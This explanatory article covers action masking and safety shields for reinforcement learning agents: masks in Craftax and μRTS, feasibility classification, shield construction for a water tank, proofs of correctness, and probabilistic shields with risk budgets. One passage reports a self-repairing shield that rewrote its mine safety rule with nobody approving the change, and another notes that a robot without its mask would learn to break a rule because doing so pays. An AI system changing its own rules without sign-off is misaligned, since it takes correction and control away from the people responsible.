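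The experiments showed the same effect in full networks, whose features change during training. Without a mask, the probability of descending where it was valid fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, until the agent had reached enough ladders to relearn the action. With a mask, the probability stayed between roughly 0.5 and 1. Craftax does not penalize invalid actions, so a badly chosen penalty cannot explain the difference.

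A common way to keep an agent exploring is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for varying its choices. Zabounidis and colleagues call this "reactive rather than preventive" because it does not directly help in states the agent has not visited, and it only counteracts the suppression once an action's probability has become very small.

After a billion steps, though, the unmasked agent had largely caught up. Its return with the highest-scoring network was 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the masked agent. The mask mainly saved time in Craftax, but in the much shorter μRTS experiment it determined whether the agent learned the task at all.

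Suppression could also matter for a rule with exceptions. Suppose the hospital penalises the lunch robot for entering cell 2 unless the patient has stopped breathing. The robot would experience thousands of ordinary nights and perhaps no emergency. If its network represents the two situations similarly, the penalties could also make it very unlikely to enter during an emergency. A mask that lifts in an emergency would not lower the logit for entering the way the penalties do, but the robot would still need a reason to go in.

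### Teaching the agent what is valid

The mask prevents suppression by keeping invalid actions out of the gradient, but this also means that training does not teach the network what makes an action valid. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the correlation between the network's internal features in states where an action was valid and states where it was not. It stayed between about 0.8 and 1.0 in masked agents but fell in unmasked agents, to about 0.3 for descending. One masked agent gave descending a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 where descending was impossible, and only the mask prevented it from choosing that action.

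Without the true mask, the masked agent's return in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Each lost point of health reduces the return by 0.1, so an agent that loses nine points of health and achieves nothing scores −0.9. In a simpler task, where an agent opens doors to reach a staircase, masked agents fell from a nearly perfect return of 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3. The μRTS agents kept much more of their performance, probably because a wasted step only delays a harvesting worker, while a Craftax agent that wastes its turns can starve or be killed.

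The remedy is *feasibility classification*. During training, the agent still acts under the true mask, but the network also has to predict, for every action, whether the mask allows it. A small classifier for each action reads the same internal features that the policy uses. Training then minimises

total loss = policy loss + λ × prediction loss

where λ sets the weight of the prediction task, 10 in the main experiments. The best version gives more weight to prediction errors that would change the agent's behaviour. Wrongly ruling out an action the agent was about to take counts for a lot, and a mistake about an action it would never choose counts for little.

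| Training in Craftax | Return with the true mask | Return with a predicted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and prediction, without this weighting | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and prediction, with this weighting | 48.8 | 43.2 |

When the best agent used its own predictions of which actions were valid as the mask, it scored 43.2, close to the 43.9 of an agent trained without a mask and tested with the true one. The best agent's score was 5.6 points lower with its own predictions than with the true mask. Learning to predict validity also raised the score with the true mask, from 45.6 to 48.8.

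The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is less reassuring for a safety rule than for a game. With 43 actions to classify at each step, a 1% error rate means 0.43 mistakes per step on average, although many would concern actions the agent was not going to take. People can inspect the predictions and correct them. Training the predictor requires correct labels, which Zabounidis and colleagues got from a function that returned the right answer for every state. They expect noisy or incomplete labels to make the predictor worse.

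Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, try to train the policy itself to follow the rule. Their agent assigns jobs to machines in a simulated factory, and its loss includes the total probability that the network gives to invalid actions. This term discourages invalid actions even if the agent never tries them. They intend the network to rely less and less on the external mask, but they report no test in which an agent trained this way works without one. If Zabounidis and colleagues are right, the extra term could also suppress actions in unvisited states where they are valid.

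Lassoued and colleagues think it is useful for the agent to learn masks that represent permanent constraints, such as the order in which a job must pass through the machines. They see no benefit in having it learn the mask for a breakdown, which is temporary. A hospital could make the same distinction between a standing rule about sleeping patients and a corridor closed for one afternoon.

### When nobody has the mask

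In every case so far, a program could determine which actions are valid. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) consider an agent that has the rule in words but sees only raw input, such as an image of a Sudoku grid. The designer supplies a precondition for each action. For example, the agent may write a 1 in a cell only if certain neighbouring cells do not already contain a 1. The agent has to learn to read the grid well enough to apply these preconditions.

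Han and colleagues' network turns the image into a probability distribution over possible descriptions of the grid, and a logical circuit rules out impossible ones, such as a cell that contains both a 1 and a 2. The agent takes the most probable description, checks each action's precondition against it, and masks the actions that fail. The network learns to improve its descriptions only from whether each move led to a violation, so nobody has to label the contents of each cell. Han and colleagues report substantially fewer violations during training than with other methods, but the agent still has to commit some violations to learn.

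In *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (October 2026), Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy ask how many such mistakes are necessary. They are motivated by problems like those in structural engineering, where an action may be a change to a building's design and checking whether the result is permissible can require a lengthy simulation. Checking every possible design in advance would take far too long.

In this model, each combination of state and action has d known features, and the mask counts the action as valid if a weighted sum of those features is positive. The agent doesn't know the weights, but every attempt, valid or not, reveals the exact value of the sum. After an invalid attempt, the agent earns nothing more for the rest of the episode.

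Suppose two features have weights 2 and −3, which the agent doesn't know. Trying an action with features (1, 0) reveals a score of 2, and trying one with features (0, 1) reveals −3. The agent can then work out that an action with features (1, 1) would score −1 and is therefore invalid, without ever trying it. Each informative attempt removes one unknown, so an agent that never repeats a known mistake makes at most d mistakes. Reboul and colleagues also prove that for some problems, every algorithm's expected loss grows in proportion to d − 1, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

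Outside the worst case, an agent can lose much less reward by choosing where to experiment. An optimistic algorithm assumes the most favourable mask consistent with what it has seen. Reboul and colleagues construct a problem in which this agent keeps trying doors at the start of an episode, where a wrong choice forfeits the whole episode. It could instead take a known safe path that yields almost as much reward and test the equivalent doors at the end, where a mistake loses almost nothing. Their alternative, λ-planning, gives the agent a fixed reward λ for reaching an untested action and plans the route there that sacrifices the least reward. In simulations with 1,000 random problems of 10 states and 5 actions, both methods improved when they began with a mask known to be close to the new one. λ-planning then did better than the optimistic algorithm in all but the simplest problems.

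The guarantee requires exact feedback. A robot that wakes a patient might learn that it did something wrong, but not get a precise number that determines how every other action would score.

### Obeying a rule and representing it

These experiments masked actions that were impossible or against a game's rules, not immoral ones. In μRTS and Craftax, an agent that loses its mask and tries an invalid action wastes a turn. The reward therefore discourages the same actions the mask blocked, and the agent could learn to avoid them with further training. When the lunch robot loses its mask and goes east from cell 1, however, the move succeeds and earns a higher return than the detour, so further training would teach the robot to break the rule.

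Correct labels are also harder to obtain for moral rules. Han and colleagues note that their "infeasible" actions could instead be unsafe or unethical ones, and the mathematics would be the same. But a game can compute whether there is a ladder under the agent, while people have to decide whether a robot may wake a patient, and they may disagree. A predictor trained on their decisions would also learn any mistakes in them.

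An agent obeys a rule if it doesn't take forbidden actions, and it represents the rule if its internal computation distinguishes forbidden actions from permitted ones. The masked agents in Craftax obeyed the rule without representing it. Feasibility classification adds a representation but doesn't by itself make the agent obey, because a network could correctly predict that an action is forbidden and still give it the highest probability. Zabounidis and colleagues' system prevents this by turning the classifier's predictions back into a mask.

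## How is a safety shield built, and what does it prove?

The masks in μRTS and Craftax only had to check whether an action was valid at that moment. A shield also has to find actions that are harmless now but make an accident unavoidable later, and its designers want to prove that it finds all of them.

### Why blocking the last fatal action is too late

Suppose a car is driving along a row of cells towards a cliff. At each step it can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1. It then moves forward as many cells as its new speed, and goes over the edge if it had that many cells left or fewer.

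If the designer removes only the actions that would send the car over the edge at the current step, a car with a speed of 5 and ten cells left keeps all three actions, since even accelerating moves it only six cells. But the car can no longer avoid the edge. If it brakes at every step, it moves four cells, then three, then two, and has one cell left at a speed of 2. Braking now moves it one cell, over the edge, and the other two actions move it further, so the mask has no action left to permit.

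To stop from speed v, the car needs (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells, which is ten at a speed of 5. It must always have more cells than that in front of it. Applying this test to the state that each action leads to gives the permitted actions at a speed of 5:

| Cells left | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| 22 or more | accelerate, hold, brake |
| 16 to 21 | hold, brake |
| 11 to 15 | brake |
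| 10 or fewer | none, because the car can no longer stop in time |

The car is not allowed to accelerate within 21 cells of the edge, even though no single action from there could take it over the edge. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives a similar example: a car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but lethal at high speed.

Looking a fixed number of steps ahead is enough for some rules but not for others. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety rules for Atari games and tested agents trained with five leading methods of the time. All of the agents broke 24 of the rules. The team then used a shield that simulated everything that could happen in the next three steps on the game's emulator. It prevented violations of the rules they considered simple, such as not letting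 a gun overheat, which an agent can obey by ceasing fire. In the bowling game, however, a ball that misses every pin does so hundreds of frames after the throw, so looking three steps ahead would reveal the miss far too late to prevent it.

### Building a shield for a water tank

The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues has no fixed horizon. Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance. The agent has to learn to save energy, while the shield enforces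 the requirements on the water level and the valve.

The designer starts by writing the rule in temporal logic:

G(level > 0)
G(level < 100)
G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))
G((close and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))

The third line requires that if the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. The fourth line requires the same for opening.

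A standard algorithm turns these formulas into a *rule automaton*, a small machine that reads the water level and valve setting each second and stores as much of the past as the rule requires. The tank's automaton needs six memory states to record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more. After a violation, the automaton moves to an error state and stays there. It counts any level below 1 or above 99 as a violation, which leaves a margin of one litre at each end.

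The designer supplies the *abstraction*, a simplified model of the environment, because the rule automaton doesn't describe how water behaves. The abstraction divides the tank into 100 levels of one litre each and specifies how the level can change in one second. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre when it is closed. The abstraction contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater. It has to include everything the real tank might do, but it may also include things the tank never does.

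The next step combines the two machines into a *safety game* between the agent and its environment. At each turn, the environment chooses what the agent observes, within the limits of the abstraction, and the agent then chooses an action. The agent wins if play never reaches the error state. Pairing each memory state with each water level gives 6 × 100 = 600 positions. The error state and what Alshiekh and colleagues call the *paradise state* bring the total to 602. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, play enters the paradise state and the agent wins.

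An algorithm solves the game by working backwards from the error state, which it marks as lost. It then marks as lost every position where the environment can produce an observation after which every action the agent can take leads to a lost position, and it repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked positions form the *winning region* W, from which the agent can avoid a violation forever. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this takes time proportional to the size of the game.

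In the tank, the backward steps look like this. Suppose the valve has been open for two seconds and must stay open for a third. The level can rise by 2 litres in that second, so the agent has lost if the level is above 97. One second earlier, with two compulsory seconds still to come, it has lost above 95. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds and up to 6 litres, so it is safe only if

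level + 3 × 2 ≤ 99, which means level ≤ 93.

The shield must therefore forbid opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Without the three-second rule, which is meant to protect the valve, the limit would be 97 litres. If the level is 95 litres and the valve is closed, the agent can still stay safe by keeping it closed.

The same reasoning applies near the bottom. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds in which the tank could lose 3 litres, so closing is safe only at level 4 or above. The shield forbids closing at a level between 3 and 4, even though the water might not fall at all afterwards, because the abstraction allows the level to fall every second.

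Once the valve has kept its setting for three seconds and is free to switch, these calculations give the following permitted settings for the next second:

| Water level | Valve is closed | Valve is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to just under 2 | open | open |
| 2 to just under 4 | open or closed | open |
| 4 to 93 | open or closed | open or closed |
| Above 93, up to 97 | closed | open or closed |
| Above 97, up to 99 | closed | closed |

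In general, if g is the current position in the game, l is the latest observation and δ(g, l, a) is the position that follows when the agent takes action a, the shield permits

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

This is the permitted action set A(s), where the state s includes the shield's memory. The designer derives the set from the rule and the abstraction rather than writing it by hand.

### Before or after the agent's choice

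A *preemptive shield* sends the agent the permitted set before it chooses, and so works as a mask. A *post-posed shield* lets the agent choose first, then passes on the action if it is permitted and replaces it with a permitted one if it is not. If the valve is closed and the level is 95, the preemptive shield offers only "close", while the post-posed shield sends "close" to the valve even if the agent chooses "open". More recent papers often call the two designs pre-shields and post-shields.

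Preemptive shields need a learning algorithm that can take a mask as input, while post-posed shields work with any agent, even one that has finished training and has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action and picks one itself only if all the ranked actions are unsafe. The designer also has to decide what reward a replaced action receives. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options, and under both, the shield has to stay on after training because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions.

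### What the proofs establish

The proof that the shield is correct assumes that play begins in the winning region. From any position in that region, whatever the environment does next, at least one action keeps play inside, and the shield permits only such actions. Play therefore never reaches the error state, which lies outside the region. The proof makes no assumption about the agent, so the guarantee holds even if the agent is untrained and acts at random, or has learned a bad policy.

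The same argument rules out *deadlock*, where the shield forbids every action, because every state in the winning region has at least one permitted action. The cliff example reached deadlock because its mask checked only one step ahead and let the car drive into a lost position.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove *minimum interference*, which means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. Suppose the shield blocks an action after some sequence of events. If the agent took that action, the environment could force a violation while staying within what the abstraction allows. The proof constructs a second environment that fits everything observed so far and gives every finite sequence of observations allowed by the abstraction some chance of occurring. Because a safety violation takes only finitely many steps, the blocked action would lead to one with a probability above zero in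 this environment, whatever the agent did afterwards. Nothing observed so far distinguishes the second environment from the real one, so any shield that guarantees the rule in both has to block the action.

Minimum interference makes the shield as permissive as the abstraction allows, but an imprecise abstraction still produces a restrictive shield. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve would be safe up to level 96, but the shield would still block it above 93 until somebody corrected the abstraction. The theorem also compares shields only by the actions they block, not by the reward the agent loses.

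The shield treats the environment as an opponent, so a rare event counts as much as a common one. Even if the outflow pipe blocks completely for three seconds only once a year, the limit of 93 applies every day. Shields that allow a small risk use probabilities instead.

### When the agent still learns

Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield doesn't prevent learning by treating it as part of the environment, as in a filtered MDP. Each state of the combined MDP pairs an environment state with a shield state. Any algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary MDPs therefore converges on this one too, and if it finds optimal policies, it finds the best policy that the shield allows.

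This argument holds only if the shield's corrections stay fixed and the agent can see the shield's memory state. A post-posed shield that picks replacements at random must therefore draw them from a fixed probability distribution. The memory state matters because, for example, at level 90 with the valve open, the rule allows the valve to close only if it has been open for at least three seconds. An agent that sees only the water level cannot tell whether the valve has been open that long, so for that agent the next state no longer depends only on the current state and action.

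Some rules, such as "never enter cell 2", don't require the rule automaton to keep a record of past events. If the robot's latest observation also determines its position in the abstraction, the robot needs no extra information and can learn as if there were no shield.

The theorem shows that a learning algorithm keeps any convergence guarantee it already has when a shield is added, but many algorithms have none. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that convergence is much less certain for neural network methods than for methods that store a separate value for every state and action in a table.

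### Testing shields in small worlds

Alshiekh and colleagues compared agents with and without shields in several simulated tasks. In the 2018 version of their paper, they replaced the submarine game Seaquest with a maze based on Pac-Man.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with four bombs | no crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | shielded agent had no negative rewards and learned faster |
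| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | no crashes | 0.6 s | best route found only by an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections |
| Car driving around a block | no crashes into walls | 2 s | shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| Seaquest | surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without divers | not reported | no violations, and about the same score |
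| Water tank | as above | under 1 s | both agents reached an optimal policy, the shielded one much sooner |
| 18×5 Pac-Man maze | no collision with the ghost | under 7 s | shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode |

On the 9×9 grid, another unshielded agent received a large penalty for unsafe actions. Unlike the shielded agent and the ordinary unshielded agent, it did not reach the maximum reward.

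The driving task shows that the abstraction may need to contain very little. The shield is told only which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall, not the car's exact position or heading. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by up to 7.5 degrees, so it can complete a right-angle turn in 12 steps, travelling 36 pixels. A warning at 60 pixels therefore gives it enough room to turn away.

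The shields had accurate information in these tests. In both grids, the abstraction matched the environment exactly. In Seaquest, the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator, while the agent had only the screen image. Part of the faster learning probably comes from this extra information, as it did with the masks in μRTS.

More recent demonstrations also use small worlds but include harder opponents. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent flies a delivery drone near a second drone, and the shield's model assumes the second drone is trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed in five runs. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions and much more training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a similar test in which a patrolling opponent tries to catch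 the agent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

### What it costs to build one

The size of the game limits what a shield can cover. One tank has 600 ordinary positions, but two tanks that share a rule have 600 × 600 = 360,000. Designers keep the number of positions down by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety, such as the heater. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports methods that handle billions of states but warns that real applications may need far more.

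Rules about motion enlarge the game further, because the shield has to store where the agent has been. The car near the cliff can change its speed by only 1 per step, which is a limit on acceleration. If a sensor reports only positions, the shield needs the last two to work out the speed. Cano and colleagues prove that, in general, a shield needs one position for a limit on speed, two for a limit on acceleration, and three for a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For limits on acceleration and beyond, they construct games in which no shield with less memory can win.

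They also found an algorithm that solves these games faster and with less memory. It deals with position first, then speed, acceleration and jerk in turn, so it never examines the jerk of a car that is already going too fast. On a 40×40 grid with limits on all of these, the standard construction took 39.7 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of memory, and theirs took 1.4 seconds and 0.2 gigabytes. On a 540×120 grid with commands of up to 16 cells per step, every method exceeded the one-minute time limit.

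Software now automates some of the remaining work. Pranger and Könighofer released a library that computes shields and connects them to standard reinforcement learning tools. For one family of grid worlds, it also generates the model. In other environments, someone still has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. Pranger and Könighofer call building faithful models a formidable challenge. Their library also represents every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces.

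### What the guarantee assumes

A shield exists only if the agent can satisfy the rule from the state it starts in. Suppose somebody installs the tank's shield when the level is 98 and the valve has been open for one second. Closing the valve now would break the three-second rule, but keeping it open for two more seconds could bring the level to 102. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) includes this condition in its theorem on the correctness of shields, which covers only games that the agent has a strategy to win.

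Designers can sometimes make a rule satisfiable by assuming more about the world. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a mine whose pump must run after the water gets high, to prevent flooding, and stay off after a sensor detects methane, to prevent an explosion. If high water and methane could occur together, no shield could satisfy both requirements. Assuming that they never do makes a shield possible, but its guarantee then depends on that assumption.

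The shield also needs correct labels. Suppose the tank's gauge reads 2 litres too low. At a true level of 95 it shows 93, so the shield permits opening, and the level can reach 101. The readings would rise from 93 to 99, as the abstraction allows, so nothing would reveal the mistake before the tank overflowed. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) addresses the similar problem of late readings. If the car near the cliff has held its speed of 5 and its latest reading, one step old, shows 11 cells left, it now has 6 and can no longer stop in time.

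Finally, the abstraction has to include everything the environment can do. Suppose a surge in water pressure pushes in 3 litres per second. Opening the valve at level 93 could then bring the tank to 102. Because the abstraction excludes such a rise, the readings would send the game to the paradise state, where every action counts as winning. From then on, the shield as constructed would permit every action and no longer protect the tank.

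Without the paradise state, the environment could win by doing something impossible, such as filling the whole tank in a second, and no shield would exist. The proof of correctness establishes that the rule can fail only after the environment has departed from the abstraction. A designer can add a fallback for such cases, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a fixed action, such as braking or landing, when a system is outside the winning region. The proof guarantees nothing after the departure, even with a fallback.

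Georgescu and colleagues tested what happens when a shield's abstraction is wrong. They trained agents to play Seaquest with a shield that assumed the submarine's oxygen fell by one unit per step. In the evaluation, oxygen fell twice as fast once it had reached a certain level. The agent with the original shield kept the oxygen rule in every training episode but broke it in every evaluation episode. An agent with a shield computed from the correct oxygen model kept the rule every time. An agent with a shield that detected the broken assumption, revised its specification and recomputed itself during the game also kept the rule every time, although its average reward fell from 225 in training to 59.

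Agents without any shield, trained to keep the expected penalty for violations under a cap, also obeyed the oxygen rule throughout. Their policies were so cautious that faster oxygen loss did not lead them to break it, but they earned rewards of only about 20. In the mine, the same kind of agent obeyed the rules in training but almost never obeyed them once methane and high water could occur together.

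The self-repairing shield also achieved full compliance in the mine, but only with a rule it had changed. The new rule no longer required the pump to run when there was methane, even if the water was high. The repair in effect gave preventing an explosion priority over preventing a flood, and nobody at the mine had to approve that change before the shield began to enforce it.

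## What can a shield promise when some risk is unavoidable?

A shield that allows no risk of a violation has to treat a one-in-a-million accident as certain. This is why the lunch robot made no deliveries on the freshly mopped floor. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone that cannot rule out a collision when other aircraft behave very irregularly.

Even where an agent can avoid all risk, the zero-risk rule may leave it little freedom. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) put a zero-risk shield on an agent crossing a small grid of slippery cells next to a pit. The shield allowed about 2% of the agent's choices. The usual remedy is to accept a small probability of violation, but the shield then needs a way to determine which individual actions fit within that limit.

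### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, judge each action against the safest alternative. For every action a in the current state, they compute val(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a. A *δ-shield* permits a if

δ · val(a) ≤ the smallest val of any available action.

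The designer picks δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it permits everything. At δ = 0.5 it permits any action with up to twice the minimum risk, so if three actions carry risks of 2%, 3% and 5%, it blocks only the 5% action. The shield always permits the safest action, so the agent always has something it can do, even in a state where the risks are 40%, 60% and 90%.

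The ratio stops being useful when some action has no risk. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the δ-shield then blocks every risky action, just as a zero-risk shield would. Heck and colleagues therefore also tested an additive version, which compares risks by their difference.

Jansen and colleagues tried their shield on Pac-Man. They estimated the probabilities of the ghosts' moves in smaller mazes, and the shield looked ten steps ahead. In a 9×7 maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In a 27×25 maze with four ghosts, the shield raised the agent's average score from −129 to 340, but the agent still won no games because ten steps of warning were not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding it. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

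### How permitted risks add up

These results show that δ-shields help, but they do not establish a limit on total risk. An example with the probabilities from Heck and colleagues' paper shows why. The courier robot has to carry blood down a corridor with three wet patches, and it has a 0.1 chance of falling on each patch it crosses. It can go round the first two but not the third.

| Courier's choices | Chance of a fall |
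|---|---|
| Go round both avoidable patches | 0.1 |
| Cross one of them | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| Cross both | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |

The hospital sets a limit of 0.2 for the whole trip, and the designer chooses δ = 0.5. At the first patch, crossing has a value of 0.19, because the courier could still go round the second, and going round has a value of 0.1. Half of 0.19 is less than 0.1, so the shield permits crossing. The comparison is the same at the second patch, so the shield permits crossing again. A courier that crosses both exceeds the limit, although each action passed the test. With ten avoidable patches instead of two, the chance of a fall could reach 69%.

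Replacing the ratio with a fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem, since 0.19 is below 0.2 at both patches. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use a shield of this kind in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield doesn't count the risk an agent has already taken, which keeps the computation manageable. They acknowledge that the agent may reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds, and in that state the shield permits only actions nearly as safe as the safest one available.

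Jansen and colleagues warned that a sequence of bad choices could violate the rule with high probability. They considered a stricter test, which assumes that the agent will make the most dangerous choices after the current one, but noted that it could leave the agent with no permitted action. This happens in the corridor if the hospital lowers its limit to 0.15. Under this test, going round the first patch counts as a risk of 0.19, because the courier might cross the second, and crossing the first counts as 0.271. The test rejects both, even though a careful courier would run a risk of only 0.1.

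A shield with a memory can handle this corridor. It permits crossing the second patch only if the courier went round the first.

### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Memory is not enough when the risks lie in different possible futures. The zero-risk shields of Alshiekh and colleagues are guaranteed to make every policy safe and never to interfere with a policy that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that when the risk limit is strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can provide both guarantees in some environments.

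Their counterexample has two branches, which in the hospital are the north and south wards. Each evening the courier gets one order, from either ward with equal probability. In both wards it can take a quiet route or a short route that is certain to wake a patient. The chance of waking somebody in an evening must be no more than 0.5.

| Policy in the north ward | Policy in the south ward | Chance of waking a patient | Within the limit? |
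|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | quiet | 0 | yes |
| short | quiet | 0.5 | yes |
| quiet | short | 0.5 | yes |
| short | short | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield never interferes with a safe policy. The policy in the second row is safe, so the shield must allow the short route when the north ward orders. The policy in the third row is also safe, so the shield must allow the short route in the south ward too. On any evening, a courier with the policy in the last row behaves exactly like one of these two safe couriers, so the shield lets it through in both wards and somebody wakes up every time. A shield that prevents this must block the short route in at least one ward, which interferes with a safe policy.

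The shield fails because it has the record of only one path, while the limit applies to all the paths together. On an evening when the courier goes to the north ward, whether the short route is acceptable depends on what the courier would have done in the south ward, and nothing that happens that evening reveals this. A limit of zero avoids the problem because every branch must then be free of risk, so the shield can judge each branch by itself.

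The argument also works for limits other than 0.5. If the courier receives an order on only one evening in five, the same four policies have risks of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the proof works for a limit of 0.1. Heck and colleagues give a construction that covers every limit between 0 and 1.

### Making the agent divide up the risk

The theorem applies to shields that receive only the agent's past and current choices. A shield can do better if the agent also declares its plans. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a risk budget and require it to specify, with every action, how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The average of these amounts, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed the current budget. No state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it.

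Before an order arrives, the evening courier has a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the north ward and 0 to the south, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each, but it cannot assign 1 to both. Each of these assignments also determines what the shield would let the courier do in the ward that doesn't order.

The same bookkeeping works in the corridor. The courier starts with 0.2, and a fall always uses up a budget of 1. If it crosses the first patch, the budget x that remains for the second has to satisfy

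0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x ≤ 0.2, which means x ≤ 0.111.

Crossing the second patch needs a risk allowance of 0.19, so the shield doesn't allow the courier to cross with certainty, but it does allow a probability of crossing of about one in eight. If the courier goes round the first patch, it keeps its full allowance of 0.2 and may cross the second.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove under mild assumptions that such a shield permits every safe policy and no unsafe ones, even if the designer knows only a range for each transition probability. This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' result because the agent supplies the missing information. The agent therefore has to learn how to use its budget as well as how to act, and the method doesn't work with a finished agent that makes no such declarations.

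### Free until shown unsafe, or restricted until shown safe

Without declarations, a shield has to assume something about the branches it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic shield*, which assumes the agent makes the safest choices there, and a *pessimistic shield*, which assumes the most dangerous ones.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of *incurred risk*, the amount by which the agent's choices have raised the lowest achievable risk:

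incurred risk = Σₖ P(hₖ) · [Qmin(sₖ, dₖ) − Vmin(sₖ)]

Here P(hₖ) is the probability of the history up to step k, given the agent's choices. Vmin(sₖ) is the lowest achievable chance of a violation from state sₖ, and Qmin(sₖ, dₖ) is the same quantity after the agent's choice dₖ, which may be random. The shield allows a choice as long as the total stays within the limit minus the lowest risk achievable at the start.

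The pessimistic shield instead adds up *incurred safety*, the amount by which the agent's choices have lowered the highest possible risk. It allows a choice only if this total is at least the difference between the highest possible risk at the start and the limit. Both shields replace a blocked choice with one of the safest actions.

Heck and colleagues work through an example with the corridor's probabilities and a limit of 0.2. The agent tosses a coin at the first patch to decide whether to cross it or go round.

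| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed later choices | safest | most dangerous |
| Risk before the choice | 0.1 | 0.271 |
| Risk after the choice | 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145 | 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305 |
| Incurred risk or safety | 0.045 | 0.0405 |
| Threshold | at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 |
| Decision | allow | block |

After blocking the coin toss, the pessimistic shield sends the courier round the first patch. This gives 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081 of incurred safety, more than the required 0.071, so the courier may then cross the second patch. The optimistic shield would let a courier cross the first patch for certain, at a risk of 0.09, but would block a crossing of the second, which would bring the total to 0.171.

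The optimistic shield can still let the courier exceed the limit. Suppose the courier tosses the coin and then crosses the second patch either way. Its incurred risk is 0.0855 if it crossed the first patch and 0.09 if it went round. Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield blocks nothing, but the overall chance of a fall is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305. The pessimistic shield prevents this by blocking the coin toss.

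The two shields differ even more in the two wards. Taking the short route in either ward adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the incurred risk, which equals the optimistic shield's budget. The optimistic shield therefore allows the short route in both wards, and the courier always wakes somebody. The pessimistic shield blocks the short route in both, although the hospital could accept it in one.

In general, the optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices along any single path could belong to some safe policy. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, and it blocks a choice only if the agent's choices so far could belong to an unsafe policy. Heck and colleagues say the optimistic shield treats a policy as innocent until proven guilty, while the pessimistic shield treats it as guilty until proven innocent.

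### Shields that use the whole allowance

The *saturated shield* lies between these two. It makes every policy safe and could not allow any more policies without losing that guarantee. The two wards have many such shields. One allows the short route only in the north ward, another only in the south, and a third in each ward with a probability of up to one half. None is more permissive than the others, because each allows policies that the others block.

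Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one, so they approach it step by step. The *offline* version of their method starts from the zero-risk shield and goes through a log of the agent's past choices. It adds each choice to the permitted ones only if the shield would still be safe afterwards. The result depends on the order of the log. If the short route through the north ward comes first, the shield permits it and later has to reject the one through the south ward.

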